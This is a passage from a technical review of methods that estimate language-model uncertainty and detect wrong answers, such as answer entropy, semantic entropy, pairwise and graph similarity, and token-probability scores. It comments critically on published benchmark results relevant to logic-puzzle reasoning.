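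Althoubi applies this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The agreement share of Google's Gemma-3-12B had an AUROC of only 0.605. The model was right on 38.6% of the responses that gave a valid option, which under the formula implies that more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses and that the ceiling was 0.735. All 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice test in the study stayed below their ceilings. But the formula's assumption may not hold for logic puzzles. A model that miscounts the word "lies" isn't guessing, and a metric that detected such miscounts could exceed the ceiling.

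### Reading the answer from the response

Semantic entropy is the entropy of samples grouped by meaning. The grouping matters when answers are sentences, because "the Plover" and "Plover came third" are the same answer in different words. On a logic puzzle, a program usually reduces each response to an object, an option, or a yes or no. Two answers then have the same meaning exactly when they are identical, so the group sizes are the vote counts and semantic entropy equals answer entropy. Grouping by meaning adds information only if it uses more of the response than the final answer.

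The program that reads the answers can introduce errors. Suppose three responses to the boat puzzle end with "Plover", one ends with "C", the letter for Plover, and one stops before it reaches an answer. A program that treats these as three different answers gets a 3–1–1 split and an entropy of 0.95. If it translates the letter and drops the unfinished response, the remaining four agree and the entropy is 0. The program can also make the entropy too low. If all five responses stop early and it records "none" for each, the entropy is 0 and an error looks unlikely.

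Such problems are common enough to affect results. Althoubi counted 20 distinct answers from one model on a four-option test, but exactly four after excluding responses that matched no option. Gemma-3-12B gave no valid option in about 7% of its GPQA responses, typically because it wrote a computed value instead of a letter. Unfinished responses are more common on harder questions. The study's four reasoning models reached the 32,768-token limit in 8% to 11% of responses to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but in fewer than 1% of responses to an easier set.

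The wording of the prompt also matters. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, tested four prompt formats on 25,316 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had none of the four answer letters among its 20 most likely next tokens on 27 questions with one format and on 24,873 with another. For the main results, they chose the format that worked best across models, forced the output to be one of the four letters and raised the limit on trace length from 4,096 to 10,240 tokens. Forcing a letter guarantees a readable answer, but the letter may be little more than a guess if the model has misunderstood the task or hasn't finished its reasoning.

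### How well disagreement detects errors

In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), Nan, He and colleagues found that answer agreement did better than stated confidence and perplexity, which both take less compute. Perplexity is based on the average log probability of the tokens, and they could not compute it for GPT-4o. The table gives AUROC on school arithmetic from GSM8K and on factual questions.

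| Model and task | Stated confidence | Perplexity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, arithmetic | 0.636 | 0.694 | 0.891 |
| Llama-3-8B, factual questions | 0.613 | 0.520 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 0.663 | – | 0.824 |
| GPT-4o, factual questions | 0.641 | – | 0.693 |

The paper also covers harder mathematics, but its stated-confidence results for that task are identical to three decimals for both models on all three measures. This looks like a copying error, so the table leaves the task out.

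Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested answer entropy on its own in *When Models Hesitate*, where they called it answer instability. They gave 130 prompts to four models, for 520 prompt-model combinations, and drew five samples for each at a temperature of 0.7. Fifty prompts were GSM8K arithmetic problems, and 50 were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The other 30 asked for text that obeyed a rule, such as a sentence about the weather without any digits. None of the 130 prompts was a logic puzzle. The error counts in the table were calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

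| Model | Wrong majority answers (of 130) | AUROC, answer entropy | 95% interval | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 0.643 | 0.514–0.768 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 0.750 | 0.659–0.836 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 0.793 | 0.710–0.872 | 0.766 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 0.799 | 0.712–0.879 | 0.799 |

Semantic entropy and answer entropy score almost the same because Arana and colleagues grouped answers by exact match after normalizing numbers and letters, which they acknowledge makes the two metrics equivalent on such tasks. The small gaps for the two OpenAI models are therefore hard to explain, as is GPT-4o having the same interval for both metrics despite different AUROCs. We can't tell from this comparison whether grouping whole responses by meaning would help.

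GPT-4o's interval is wide because it made only 14 errors. The mix of tasks may explain its lower AUROC, because it made no errors on the rule-following prompts, where entropy did best by far. Arana and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's high accuracy lowered its AUROC, but this seems less likely because Claude Sonnet 4.5 made only 19 errors and has the highest AUROC of the four models.

| Task | Wrong majority answers | AUROC |
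|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (school arithmetic) | 12 of 200 | 0.680 |
| Multiple choice | 59 of 200 | 0.656 |
| Constraint-following | 30 of 120 | 0.963 |

The figure of 0.963 is weak evidence of how well the metric would work on logic puzzles. On the rule-following prompts, the entropy was calculated from the verdicts of a program that checked whether each response obeyed the rule, so the metric already used information about which responses were correct. Anyone with such a checker could use it directly and wouldn't need an uncertainty metric. The equivalent for a logic puzzle would be to mark each sample against the solution.

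The reasoning figure is closer to what we want to know, but it is based on 12 errors, none of them from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Moving one wrong answer from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.08. The figure also combines four models with different accuracies. At 0.680, it is lower than the 0.824 that Nan and colleagues report for GPT-4o on arithmetic problems from the same collection, but the difference may be mostly noise, especially since GPT-4o made only two of the 12 errors.

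In the paper, 40 of the 421 unanimous answers were wrong (9.5%), compared with 61 of the 99 answers with any disagreement (62%). Flagging every disagreement would catch 60% of the errors and wrongly flag 9% of the right answers, but no entropy threshold could catch the 40 unanimous errors. The paper's coverage figures imply that even when only one of the five samples differed, slightly more than half of the majority answers were wrong.

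Althoubi ran a larger test, again without logic puzzles. Eight open models answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, with eight samples each at a temperature of 0.6. Averaged over the five test sets, the AUROC of answer entropy was between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model, and it never fell below 0.599 on any set. Agreement was the strongest single signal. Combining it with five others, including token probabilities and response length, did not improve performance on the four test sets that Althoubi had not used to fit the combination.

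### Agreement as a probability

Müller and colleagues used 685,000 responses from 12 models to test how well agreement among answers estimates the probability that an answer is right. They took 250 questions from each of eight science and mathematics test sets, drew ten responses per prompt and scored each response by how often the others agreed with it. This score, called answer frequency, was the best calibrated of the four methods tested. The models' stated confidence and the probability they assigned to "true" when asked about their own answers were both high whether or not the answer was right. The fourth method multiplied scores for individual tokens, which gave values near zero for almost any long response.

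Müller and colleagues also warn against judging methods by expected calibration error alone, because it can be zero even for a constant score that detects no errors. They therefore plot accuracy at each level of confidence and report the distribution of scores, which shows when a method returns nearly the same score every time.

Their multiple-choice results don't apply directly to puzzles with lettered options, because the model judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect. A model that rejected every option would be completely consistent and still be right on three judgements out of four. In the logical deduction and tracking tasks, the model has to pick one option from the list. The three arithmetic sets are a closer match because the model had to produce a number, and answer frequency was well calibrated on those sets too.

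Ding found much worse calibration when models chose among the four GPQA options directly. In that study, 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models at a temperature of 1, on GPQA and AIME questions. The rank correlation between agreement share and a correct majority was always positive but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, 77% of GPT-4.1's results had an agreement share of at least 0.8, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Noise in the agreement share can't explain this, because there were 50 samples per question.

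The participants wrote their own prompts and nobody recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated part of the experiment with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini both got 48% right, but their average agreement shares were 0.89 and 0.82, respectively. So higher agreement in one model than in another is not evidence that it is more accurate.

Ding's GPT-4.1 results came from prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. On GPT-4.1-mini, asking for the steps lowered the error rate among high-agreement GPQA answers from 39% to 28%. Some of the agreement also came from the position of the options. Althoubi reports that the accuracy of the majority answer in Ding's data fell from 50% to 29% when the options were reordered. For logic puzzles with lettered options, shuffling the options between samples and counting votes for the boat or object itself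 would be safer, because a preference for one letter would then show up as disagreement.

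## Similarity among whole responses

Samples that give the same final answer may still have different traces, and several uncertainty metrics use these differences. Some metrics group responses with the same meaning and measure how the samples spread over the groups. Others score the similarity of each pair of responses. Researchers designed most of these metrics for short answers to factual questions, and long traces cause problems for several of them.

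### Grouping responses by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with texts such as "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", which differ in wording but not in meaning. A program first draws several samples. It then compares them using an entailment classifier, a small language model that reads two texts and decides whether one implies the other (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Two responses go into the same group only if each implies the other. The program puts the question in front of each response, because "Paris" on its own doesn't imply anything. Finally, it adds up the probabilities in each group c and computes the entropy over the groups:

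SE = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) = Σ_{s in c} p(s)

In an example from the paper, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three texts is 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a semantic entropy of 0.33. If token probabilities aren't available, p(c) can be the fraction of samples in the group. This version is called discrete semantic entropy.

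The 2023 paper estimated the entropy by averaging −ln p(c) over the groups. For the Paris example, that average is 1.20, because the rare answer counts as much as the common one. OATML, the Oxford group behind the method, reports in its post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that weighting each term by its probability worked much better. Results for "semantic entropy" from before and after this change are therefore not directly comparable.

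The method also depends on the classifier. Kuhn and colleagues checked it against 300 hand-labelled responses and found it right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another, but these were short answers. OATML describes one case where it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, though the question was which of them a disease inflames, and another where it separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) shows that the classifier can also separate two correct explanations that present the same facts in a different order. Replacing the classifier doesn't clearly help. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared groupings by an entailment classifier, a general language model and an embedding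 method with a human's groupings, and none of the three was best on every measure.

Two-way entailment is a strict test for reasoning traces, since one extra step in either trace is enough to fail it. If no two of five traces pass, each forms its own group and the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. When that happens on every puzzle, right and wrong answers get the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. For paragraph-length text, the Oxford group extracts individual claims rather than grouping whole responses. It then generates questions that each claim would answer and measures semantic entropy on new answers to those questions.

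### Scoring pairs of responses

Pairwise methods allow for degrees of similarity. An early one comes from machine translation. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, produced n different translations of a sentence by randomly switching off parts of the network. They then averaged the similarity over all pairs:

lexical similarity = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} sim(h_i, h_j)

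Here h_i is the i-th translation and sim is Meteor, a score for how closely two translations match. Kuhn and colleagues used the same average with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, used Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either:

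J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

They point out that it ignores word order and misses negation.

Embedding methods convert each response into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. The usual score for two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* averages this over all pairs. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) combines the two approaches by grouping the embeddings and computing the entropy over the groups.

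Non-contradiction probability uses the entailment classifier but counts only conflicts. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, credit it to Jiuhai Chen and Jonas Mueller. It compares one response y with m others:

NCP = (1/m) Σ_j [1 − (c(y, y_j) + c(y_j, y))/2]

where c is the classifier's probability that the two texts contradict each other. The formula averages both orders because the classifier can give different results when the texts change places.

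Lin and colleagues also treated the m responses as points in a graph, with the similarity w_ij as the strength of the link between responses i and j. The similarity can be Jaccard, the probability of entailment, or one minus the probability of contradiction. The degree of a response is the sum of its links, including a link of 1 to itself. With the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D and the links in a matrix W, the normalized graph Laplacian is L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2). Its eigenvalues λ_k are numbers that summarize how the graph is connected. If responses are either fully linked or not linked at all, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups. Lin and colleagues derived three uncertainty metrics from the graph:

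- Eigenvalues: U = Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k), roughly the number of different meanings.
- Degree: U = trace(mI − D)/m², the average distance between responses.
- Eccentricity: U = ‖(v_1 − v̄, …, v_m − v̄)‖, where v_j holds the coordinates of response j in the first few eigenvectors of L and v̄ is their average. It measures how far the responses lie from their common centre.

Degree and eccentricity also score each response separately, so unlike answer entropy, they could help choose between responses to the same puzzle. All three metrics average the two directions of entailment. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) keeps the directions separate, so its graph records when a detailed answer implies a vague one but not the reverse.

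Kernel language entropy, from Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, also starts from a graph. A link gets 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, summed over both directions. The method then spreads similarity along the links, as heat would spread through a network, and measures the entropy of the result:

K = exp(−t(D − W)), scaled so that its eigenvalues add up to 1

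KLE = −Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the scaled K, and t sets how far the similarity spreads. Nikitin and colleagues proved that for any grouping of the responses, some choice of K makes this entropy equal to semantic entropy. Other choices of K let two groups count as partly similar.

### The measures on three short responses

Suppose a coin is under the left of three cups. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right cups. Where is the coin? It goes to the middle and then to the right. Here are three possible responses:

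- A: "The first swap moves the coin to the middle. The second swap moves it to the right."
- B: "The first swap moves the coin to the middle. The second swap moves it to the left."
- C: "Working backwards, whatever ends on the right began on the left. The coin began on the left, so it ends on the right."

Responses A and B differ in one word but give conflicting answers, while A and C reach the same answer through different reasoning. A useful metric should therefore assign more uncertainty to A and B than to A and C.

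The table assumes that the entailment classifier labels A and B as contradictory. It gives two cases for A and C, because C never mentions the middle cup and a classifier might label the pair neutral. All scores are uncertainties, so similarities are subtracted from 1. The value of t is 1.

| Measure | A and B | A and C, if neutral | A and C, if equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
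| Graph eigenvalues, from Jaccard | 1.10 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Graph degree, from Jaccard | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Semantic entropy (discrete) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Graph eigenvalues, from entailment | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Graph degree, from entailment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Non-contradiction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Every measure based on word overlap wrongly rates A and B as more similar than A and C. Rouge-L, for example, gives a similarity of 0.94 for A and B and 0.35 for A and C. Longer traces make this worse, because changing one word in 200 still leaves a Rouge-L similarity of 0.995. Embedding similarity can't be calculated by hand, but it may have the same problem, since A and B are about the same cups, coin and swaps.

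Semantic entropy and the entailment graphs rank the pairs correctly only if the classifier labels A and C as equivalent. Kernel language entropy ranks them correctly either way because it treats neutral pairs as more alike than contradictory ones. Eccentricity isn't in the table because it can't distinguish one pair from another. For any two responses, however similar, it is 1 if the calculation keeps both eigenvectors and 0 if it keeps only the one that has the same value for every response.

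Non-contradiction also gets both cases right, but it can miss poor responses that don't contradict each other. Lin and colleagues show ten responses to a question about why the plague of Athens was so devastating. Most were poor, and one was just "because they were", but few contradicted each other, so the contradiction-based graph indicated little uncertainty. An unfinished trace could go undetected in the same way. If the classifier misses the one changed word and labels A and B equivalent, they get the scores in the last column, and every measure that relies on the classifier fails.

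### Results on questions, arithmetic and code

In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, all on question answering, the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of graph measure, and entailment worked best. When they kept only the half of the trivia answers with the lowest uncertainty by degree, accuracy rose from 62% to around 90%.

Nikitin and colleagues compared kernel language entropy with other metrics on 60 combinations of model and dataset, drawing ten answers per question at a temperature of 1. On SVAMP, a dataset of arithmetic word problems, kernel language entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 for Llama 2 70B Chat and 0.77 for Falcon 40B Instruct, against 0.62 and 0.66 for semantic entropy. These are large gaps for problems whose answers are single numbers. Part of the gap may come from the entailment classifier grouping numbers badly. If so, counting the final numbers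 directly would also have closed that part, but the study did not include such a count as a baseline.

*Can LLMs Recognize Their Own Analogical Hallucinations?* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these metrics on longer reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 answered 200 arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 200 programming problems from Codeforces. The prompt asked the model to recall a similar problem and solve the new one by analogy. People scored each response from 0 to 100. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

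| Metric | GPT-3.5, arithmetic | GPT-3.5, code | GPT-4, arithmetic | GPT-4, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | 0.187 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.215 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.285 | 0.101 | 0.296 | 0.113 |
| Graph eigenvalues | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.027 |
| Eccentricity | −0.014 | 0.014 | −0.005 | 0.021 |
| Degree | −0.135 | −0.018 | −0.127 | −0.012 |
| LUQ | −0.106 | −0.136 | −0.101 | −0.130 |

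LUQ (long-text uncertainty quantification) averages the entailment scores over pairs of responses. Chen and colleagues suggest that lexical similarity does well on arithmetic because correct solutions tend to repeat the same expressions, whereas correct programs can look very different. They attribute the poor results of the graph measures and LUQ to valid solutions with different structures, which an entailment classifier may label as conflicting. That doesn't explain why kernel language entropy did better, since its original form uses the same kind of classifier.

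Problems with the paper's formulas also make these numbers hard to interpret. The formulas compare tokens within one response, while the original methods compare several. Lexical similarity becomes a cosine between token embeddings, and kernel language entropy becomes a sum of logarithms without any eigenvalues. LUQ becomes the variance among neighbouring embeddings, although *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) gives the entailment version as the standard definition. The eigenvalue formula adds up all the eigenvalues of the Laplacian. For the ordinary Laplacian D − W, without links from a token to itself, that sum equals the sum of the degrees, which is the paper's formula for the degree measure. The two metrics would then have identical scores, but the table shows different ones.

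Chen and colleagues ran the metrics with an existing software library, so the results may well follow the original definitions rather than the printed formulas. The same may be true of PRR, which they define as a ratio of two areas. That ratio can't be negative, yet ten of the 24 values are. A less favourable possible explanation is that they used the printed degree formula as an uncertainty score without reversing it. The formula rises when the parts of a response are similar, so this mistake would produce a negative PRR even if the formula detected errors well.

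Two tables in the paper also disagree on lexical similarity for code. One gives 0.101 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.113 for GPT-4, while the other gives 0.028 and 0.075 for what should be the same measurements, and the text gives a third figure, 0.092. The arithmetic result is more consistent but depends heavily on the prompt. When the models solved the same problems without an analogy, the PRR fell to −0.002 and 0.011 for lexical similarity and to 0.103 and 0.115 for kernel language entropy. Chen and colleagues interpret the higher PRR with analogies as lower uncertainty in the model, but PRR measures how well a metric ranks answers. A model could become more uncertain about every answer without any change in PRR.

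They also did not test agreement among final answers, which Nan and colleagues had found to work well on GSM8K. So their results don't show whether comparing whole solutions is better than comparing only the final answers.

### Logical relations between answers

Two answers can differ without conflicting. If three samples say that the coin is on the right and two say only that it isn't on the left, semantic entropy is 0.67, although all five could be true. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, address this with a score called logical graph uncertainty. It groups answers in the same way as semantic entropy, then draws an arrow from each specific answer to the vaguer ones it implies. The probability of a vague answer is added to the specific answers that imply it, and the totals are rescaled to sum to one. The final score is

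LGU = (1 + I) · H

where H is the entropy over the most specific answers and I is the fraction of pairs of them that are incompatible. In the coin example, "on the right" is the only most specific answer, so the score is 0. If the two other samples had said "on the left", H would be 0.67 and I would be 1, for a score of 1.35.

Dong and colleagues tested the score on four question-answering datasets with eight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its AUROC was up to 7.1 percentage points higher than semantic entropy's. With Falcon-7B-instruct on questions from web searches, the score's AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.681 for semantic entropy and 0.732 for kernel language entropy. The reported margins of error are about 0.05, so the lead over kernel language entropy could be noise. The gain over semantic entropy tended to be larger on datasets where more questions had answers that implied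 one another, and it was negligible where fewer than half of the questions had such answers.

None of this helps with the final answers to our logic puzzles. Only one boat can finish third, for example, so different answers are always incompatible and none implies another. I is therefore 1 whenever the samples disagree, and the score is twice the answer entropy, so its AUROC is the same.

### Comparing the structure of the reasoning

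Another approach represents each trace as a graph, with statements as points and arrows showing which statements depend on which. The distance between two traces is the graph edit distance, the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one graph into the other by replacing, adding or removing parts. Replacing a statement with one of similar meaning has a low weight, so rewording adds little to the distance.

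In *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, Da, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models split each question into sub-questions, answer them and connect the answers into a graph. Their uncertainty metric is the variance of the distances between graphs. This is an odd choice, because the variance over distinct pairs is zero both when all the graphs are identical and when they are all equally far apart.

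Revalor, Quer and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHEVAL*, use the average distance instead. They sampled 20 traces per question at a temperature of 0.7, each with three to six steps, and had GPT-4o break the steps into simple facts. The similarity of two graphs is

S = 0.4 · s + 0.6 · exp(−5g²)

where s is the similarity of their conclusions and g is the edit distance divided by the average size of the graphs. In the paper's example, two traces with s = 0.98 and g = 0.18 have a similarity of 0.90. The uncertainty is 1 − 1/(1 + d), where d is the average of 1 − S over all pairs.

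Neither paper tested whether its metric detects wrong answers. Both measured how the metric correlates with faithfulness, or how much the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. One test of faithfulness shows the model longer and longer portions of its own reasoning and checks whether it reaches its answer before seeing all of it. A good metric should correlate negatively with faithfulness. But a model that misreads a clue and then reasons carefully from the misreading is faithful and wrong, so a metric can have the expected correlation and still miss errors.

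Even by this standard, the correlations are mostly weak. On GSM8K, Da and colleagues reported −0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B and −0.35 for GPT-4o-mini, but +0.12 for Phi-4. Simpler comparisons of the same explanations often gave correlations with the wrong sign, such as +0.28 for embedding distance on Phi-4. Revalor and colleagues covered six datasets, including arithmetic, medical questions and competition mathematics, but no logic puzzles. Sixteen of their 18 correlations were negative, but 12 of the 18 had a magnitude below 0.2. The strongest was −0.54, for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on 2026 AIME problems.

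It is also unclear how much the graphs contribute. When Revalor and colleagues varied the weight on the conclusions from 0 to 1 with Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation changed by at most 0.085 on any dataset. A score based only on the conclusions would therefore have done nearly as well.

### When full traces add information

The entropy of the traces, as Revalor and colleagues show, is the sum of two parts:

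H(trace) = H(answer) + H(trace | answer)

The second part is the variation among traces that reach the same answer. This is all that full traces can add to answer entropy, and it is better to keep the two parts separate because the total can hide disagreement between answers. If five samples have five different traces, the total is 1.61 whether the answers are unanimous or split four to one. The second part accounts for all of the total when the answers are unanimous, but only 1.11 when they are split, with the other 0.50 coming from the answers.

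Comparing full traces is therefore most useful when the answers agree, because answer entropy can't detect unanimous errors like those in the experiment by Arana and colleagues. The comparison can detect them only if traces vary more when they lead to a wrong answer than when they lead to a right one. Differences in wording or step order don't meet this condition, because correct solutions also differ in those ways.

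Logic puzzles allow a more direct comparison, because their intermediate results can be checked against each other. In a tracking puzzle, all correct traces that follow the swaps in order must agree on who holds each object after each swap. In a deduction puzzle, correct traces can use the clues in any order but must end with the same complete arrangement. A program could extract these states or arrangements from each trace and measure how often they agree. Seven objects allow 5,040 arrangements but only seven answers to which one came third, so two samples can easily agree on the answer and still disagree about the rest.

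Comparing whole responses may help most on truth-teller puzzles, because two mistakes can cancel out. In the puzzle with Ines and Pia, suppose that in one sample the model misreads Karl's statement as "Ines tells the truth" and Ravi's as "Mona lies". It then wrongly concludes that Karl tells the truth and Mona lies, but still correctly answers that Pia lies. A correct sample agrees about Pia and disagrees about Karl and Mona. This disagreement proves that one of the traces contains a mistake, but not that the final answer is wrong. It would help detect wrong answers only if the model also makes more uncancelled mistakes on puzzles where its traces conflict. Neither of the two studies of reasoning graphs tested this.

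Traces that share a mistake will also agree on the intermediate results. Revalor and colleagues simulated this by replacing some of the 20 traces for each question with near-copies of one of them. Their coherence score, which is 1 minus the uncertainty, stayed at or slightly below its starting level until about 30% to 40% of the traces were copies, then rose sharply. When all the traces were copies, it reached 0.88 to 0.92 on every dataset. The calculation does not take into account whether the copied trace is right.

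## Token probabilities along the reasoning, and locating the wrong step

Comparing samples requires running the model several times, but a single trace already provides token probabilities. These vary along the trace, so they might also help find the step where the reasoning went wrong.

### Scores from a single trace

Let p_t be the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote at position t, and n the number of tokens in the trace. Four scores are common:

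- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −ln p_t. It is zero for a token the model was certain to write and grows as the token becomes less likely.
- Perplexity is exp((1/n) Σ_t −ln p_t), the exponential of the average NLL.
- Token entropy is −Σ_j p_j ln p_j at one position, where j runs over the whole vocabulary. Researchers usually take its average or maximum over the trace.
- Self-certainty is −(1/nV) Σ_t Σ_j ln(V · p_tj), where V is the size of the vocabulary and p_tj the probability of token j at position t. It is zero if all tokens are equally likely and rises as the distribution becomes more concentrated, so a low value means high uncertainty.

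At a temperature of 1, the three boats have probabilities of 0.665 for Plover, 0.245 for Heron and 0.090 for Kestrel. The NLL is 0.41 if the software draws Plover and 2.41 if it draws Kestrel. The entropy is 0.83 in both cases, because it is calculated from all three probabilities regardless of which boat is drawn. If these three tokens were the whole vocabulary, the self-certainty would be 0.31.

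Averaging over a long trace can hide one doubtful token. Suppose 199 tokens in a 200-token trace each have a probability of 99%, and the remaining token, "Heron", has a probability of 24.5%. The trace's perplexity is 1.017, compared with 1.010 if every token had a probability of 99%. The maximum NLL rises much more, from 0.01 to 1.41, but it would rise just as much for a harmless but unusual word.

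Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced self-certainty, a metric for choosing among several responses, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. On one level of a competition mathematics set, correct responses from Llama-3.1-8B had higher self-certainty on average than wrong ones, while perplexity tended to favour responses that never reached an answer. However, choosing the response with the highest self-certainty was less accurate than a majority vote on mathematics, so they recommend using self-certainty to weight the votes.

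Self-certainty also gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, however unlikely the token is, so it depends almost entirely on tokens the model would hardly ever write. A near tie between two leading candidates, such as "left" and "right", has almost no direct effect on it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, moving those two candidates from 50–50 to 99–1 changes self-certainty by only about 0.00003 if the other tokens keep their tiny probabilities, while the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06.

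Simple averages do carry some information about errors. *REWIND* (2026) collected about 20 responses to each of 500 competition mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The AUROC was 0.746 for mean token entropy, 0.724 for the largest jump in entropy between neighbouring tokens and 0.677 for the highest entropy in the response. Part of this performance may come from recognizing hard problems, as with the scores that Zhou and colleagues tested.

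Token probabilities also estimate the chance of being right poorly. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on four sets of competition mathematics. The average calibration error was 42.4% for mean token probability and 39.3% for inverse perplexity. For Qwen2.5-7B, the calibration error of the mean probability was about 45% both on a set where the model got 76% right and on one where it got 13% right. We would expect this if the confidence was always near 0.95 and the researchers scored equal numbers of right and wrong traces. Li and colleagues reduced the average error to 13.0% by counting the tokens at which two models' predictions strongly differed. Their confidence score falls linearly from 0.95 with no such tokens to 0.05 with ten or more.

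*Think Just Enough* (2025) found no entropy threshold that worked across models and benchmarks, so each combination of model and benchmark needs its own marked examples to set a threshold.

### Doubt about the wording and doubt about the logic

A low token probability may only mean that there are several good ways to write the sentence. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an object tracking puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, in which football players trade positions. At one point Alice, the right midfielder, swaps with Claire, the goalkeeper. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that Alice was now goalkeeper but put Claire at left midfielder instead of right. The last swap didn't involve Claire, so the final answer was wrong too.

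Llama gave the wrong word "left" a probability of 0.773 and the correct word "right" 0.222. Later it began its last sentence with "At the end of the match". The word "At" had a probability of only 0.252, with "After" at 0.222 and "Now" at 0.173, but all three openings led to the same answer. The harmless "At" still had a higher NLL than the wrong "left" (1.38 versus 0.26) and higher entropy (at least 1.35 versus about 0.6), so checking the most uncertain token first would not locate the error.

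Connectives are common among high-entropy tokens. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) lists "For", "Since", "Given" and "First" among them, and interprets them as points where a new step of reasoning begins. High entropy at a connective may reflect a real choice between two lines of reasoning, but both can be valid. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that entropy can also be low because the model settled on a wrong path too early.

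### The shape of the uncertainty curve

A researcher can look at how uncertainty changes from the beginning of a trace to the end, instead of reducing the trace to one average. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding on GSM8K arithmetic and on ProntoQA, a set of short deduction problems.

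They computed three kinds of uncertainty at every token: token entropy; p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, a measure that peaks when p is one half; and the squared length of the gradient of p with respect to the model's parameters, meant to estimate how poorly the training data support the prediction. They computed each kind for both the next token and the model's eventual answer, which gives six curves per trace.

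Five features summarize each curve: its averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how well that line fits. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the resulting 30 features, separately for each model and task, and tested it on traces not used in training. The table gives the AUROC of their logistic regression and of self-certainty.

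| Model | Arithmetic, curve features | Arithmetic, self-certainty | ProntoQA, curve features | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

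The curve features work fairly well on arithmetic for all five models, but on deduction their scores range from near chance to 0.80. Qwen 2.5 has the highest score on arithmetic and the lowest on ProntoQA, so good performance on arithmetic doesn't reliably predict good performance on deduction. ProntoQA answers are true or false, which may explain some of the low scores, because by Althoubi's formula the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 for a model that only guesses between two options.

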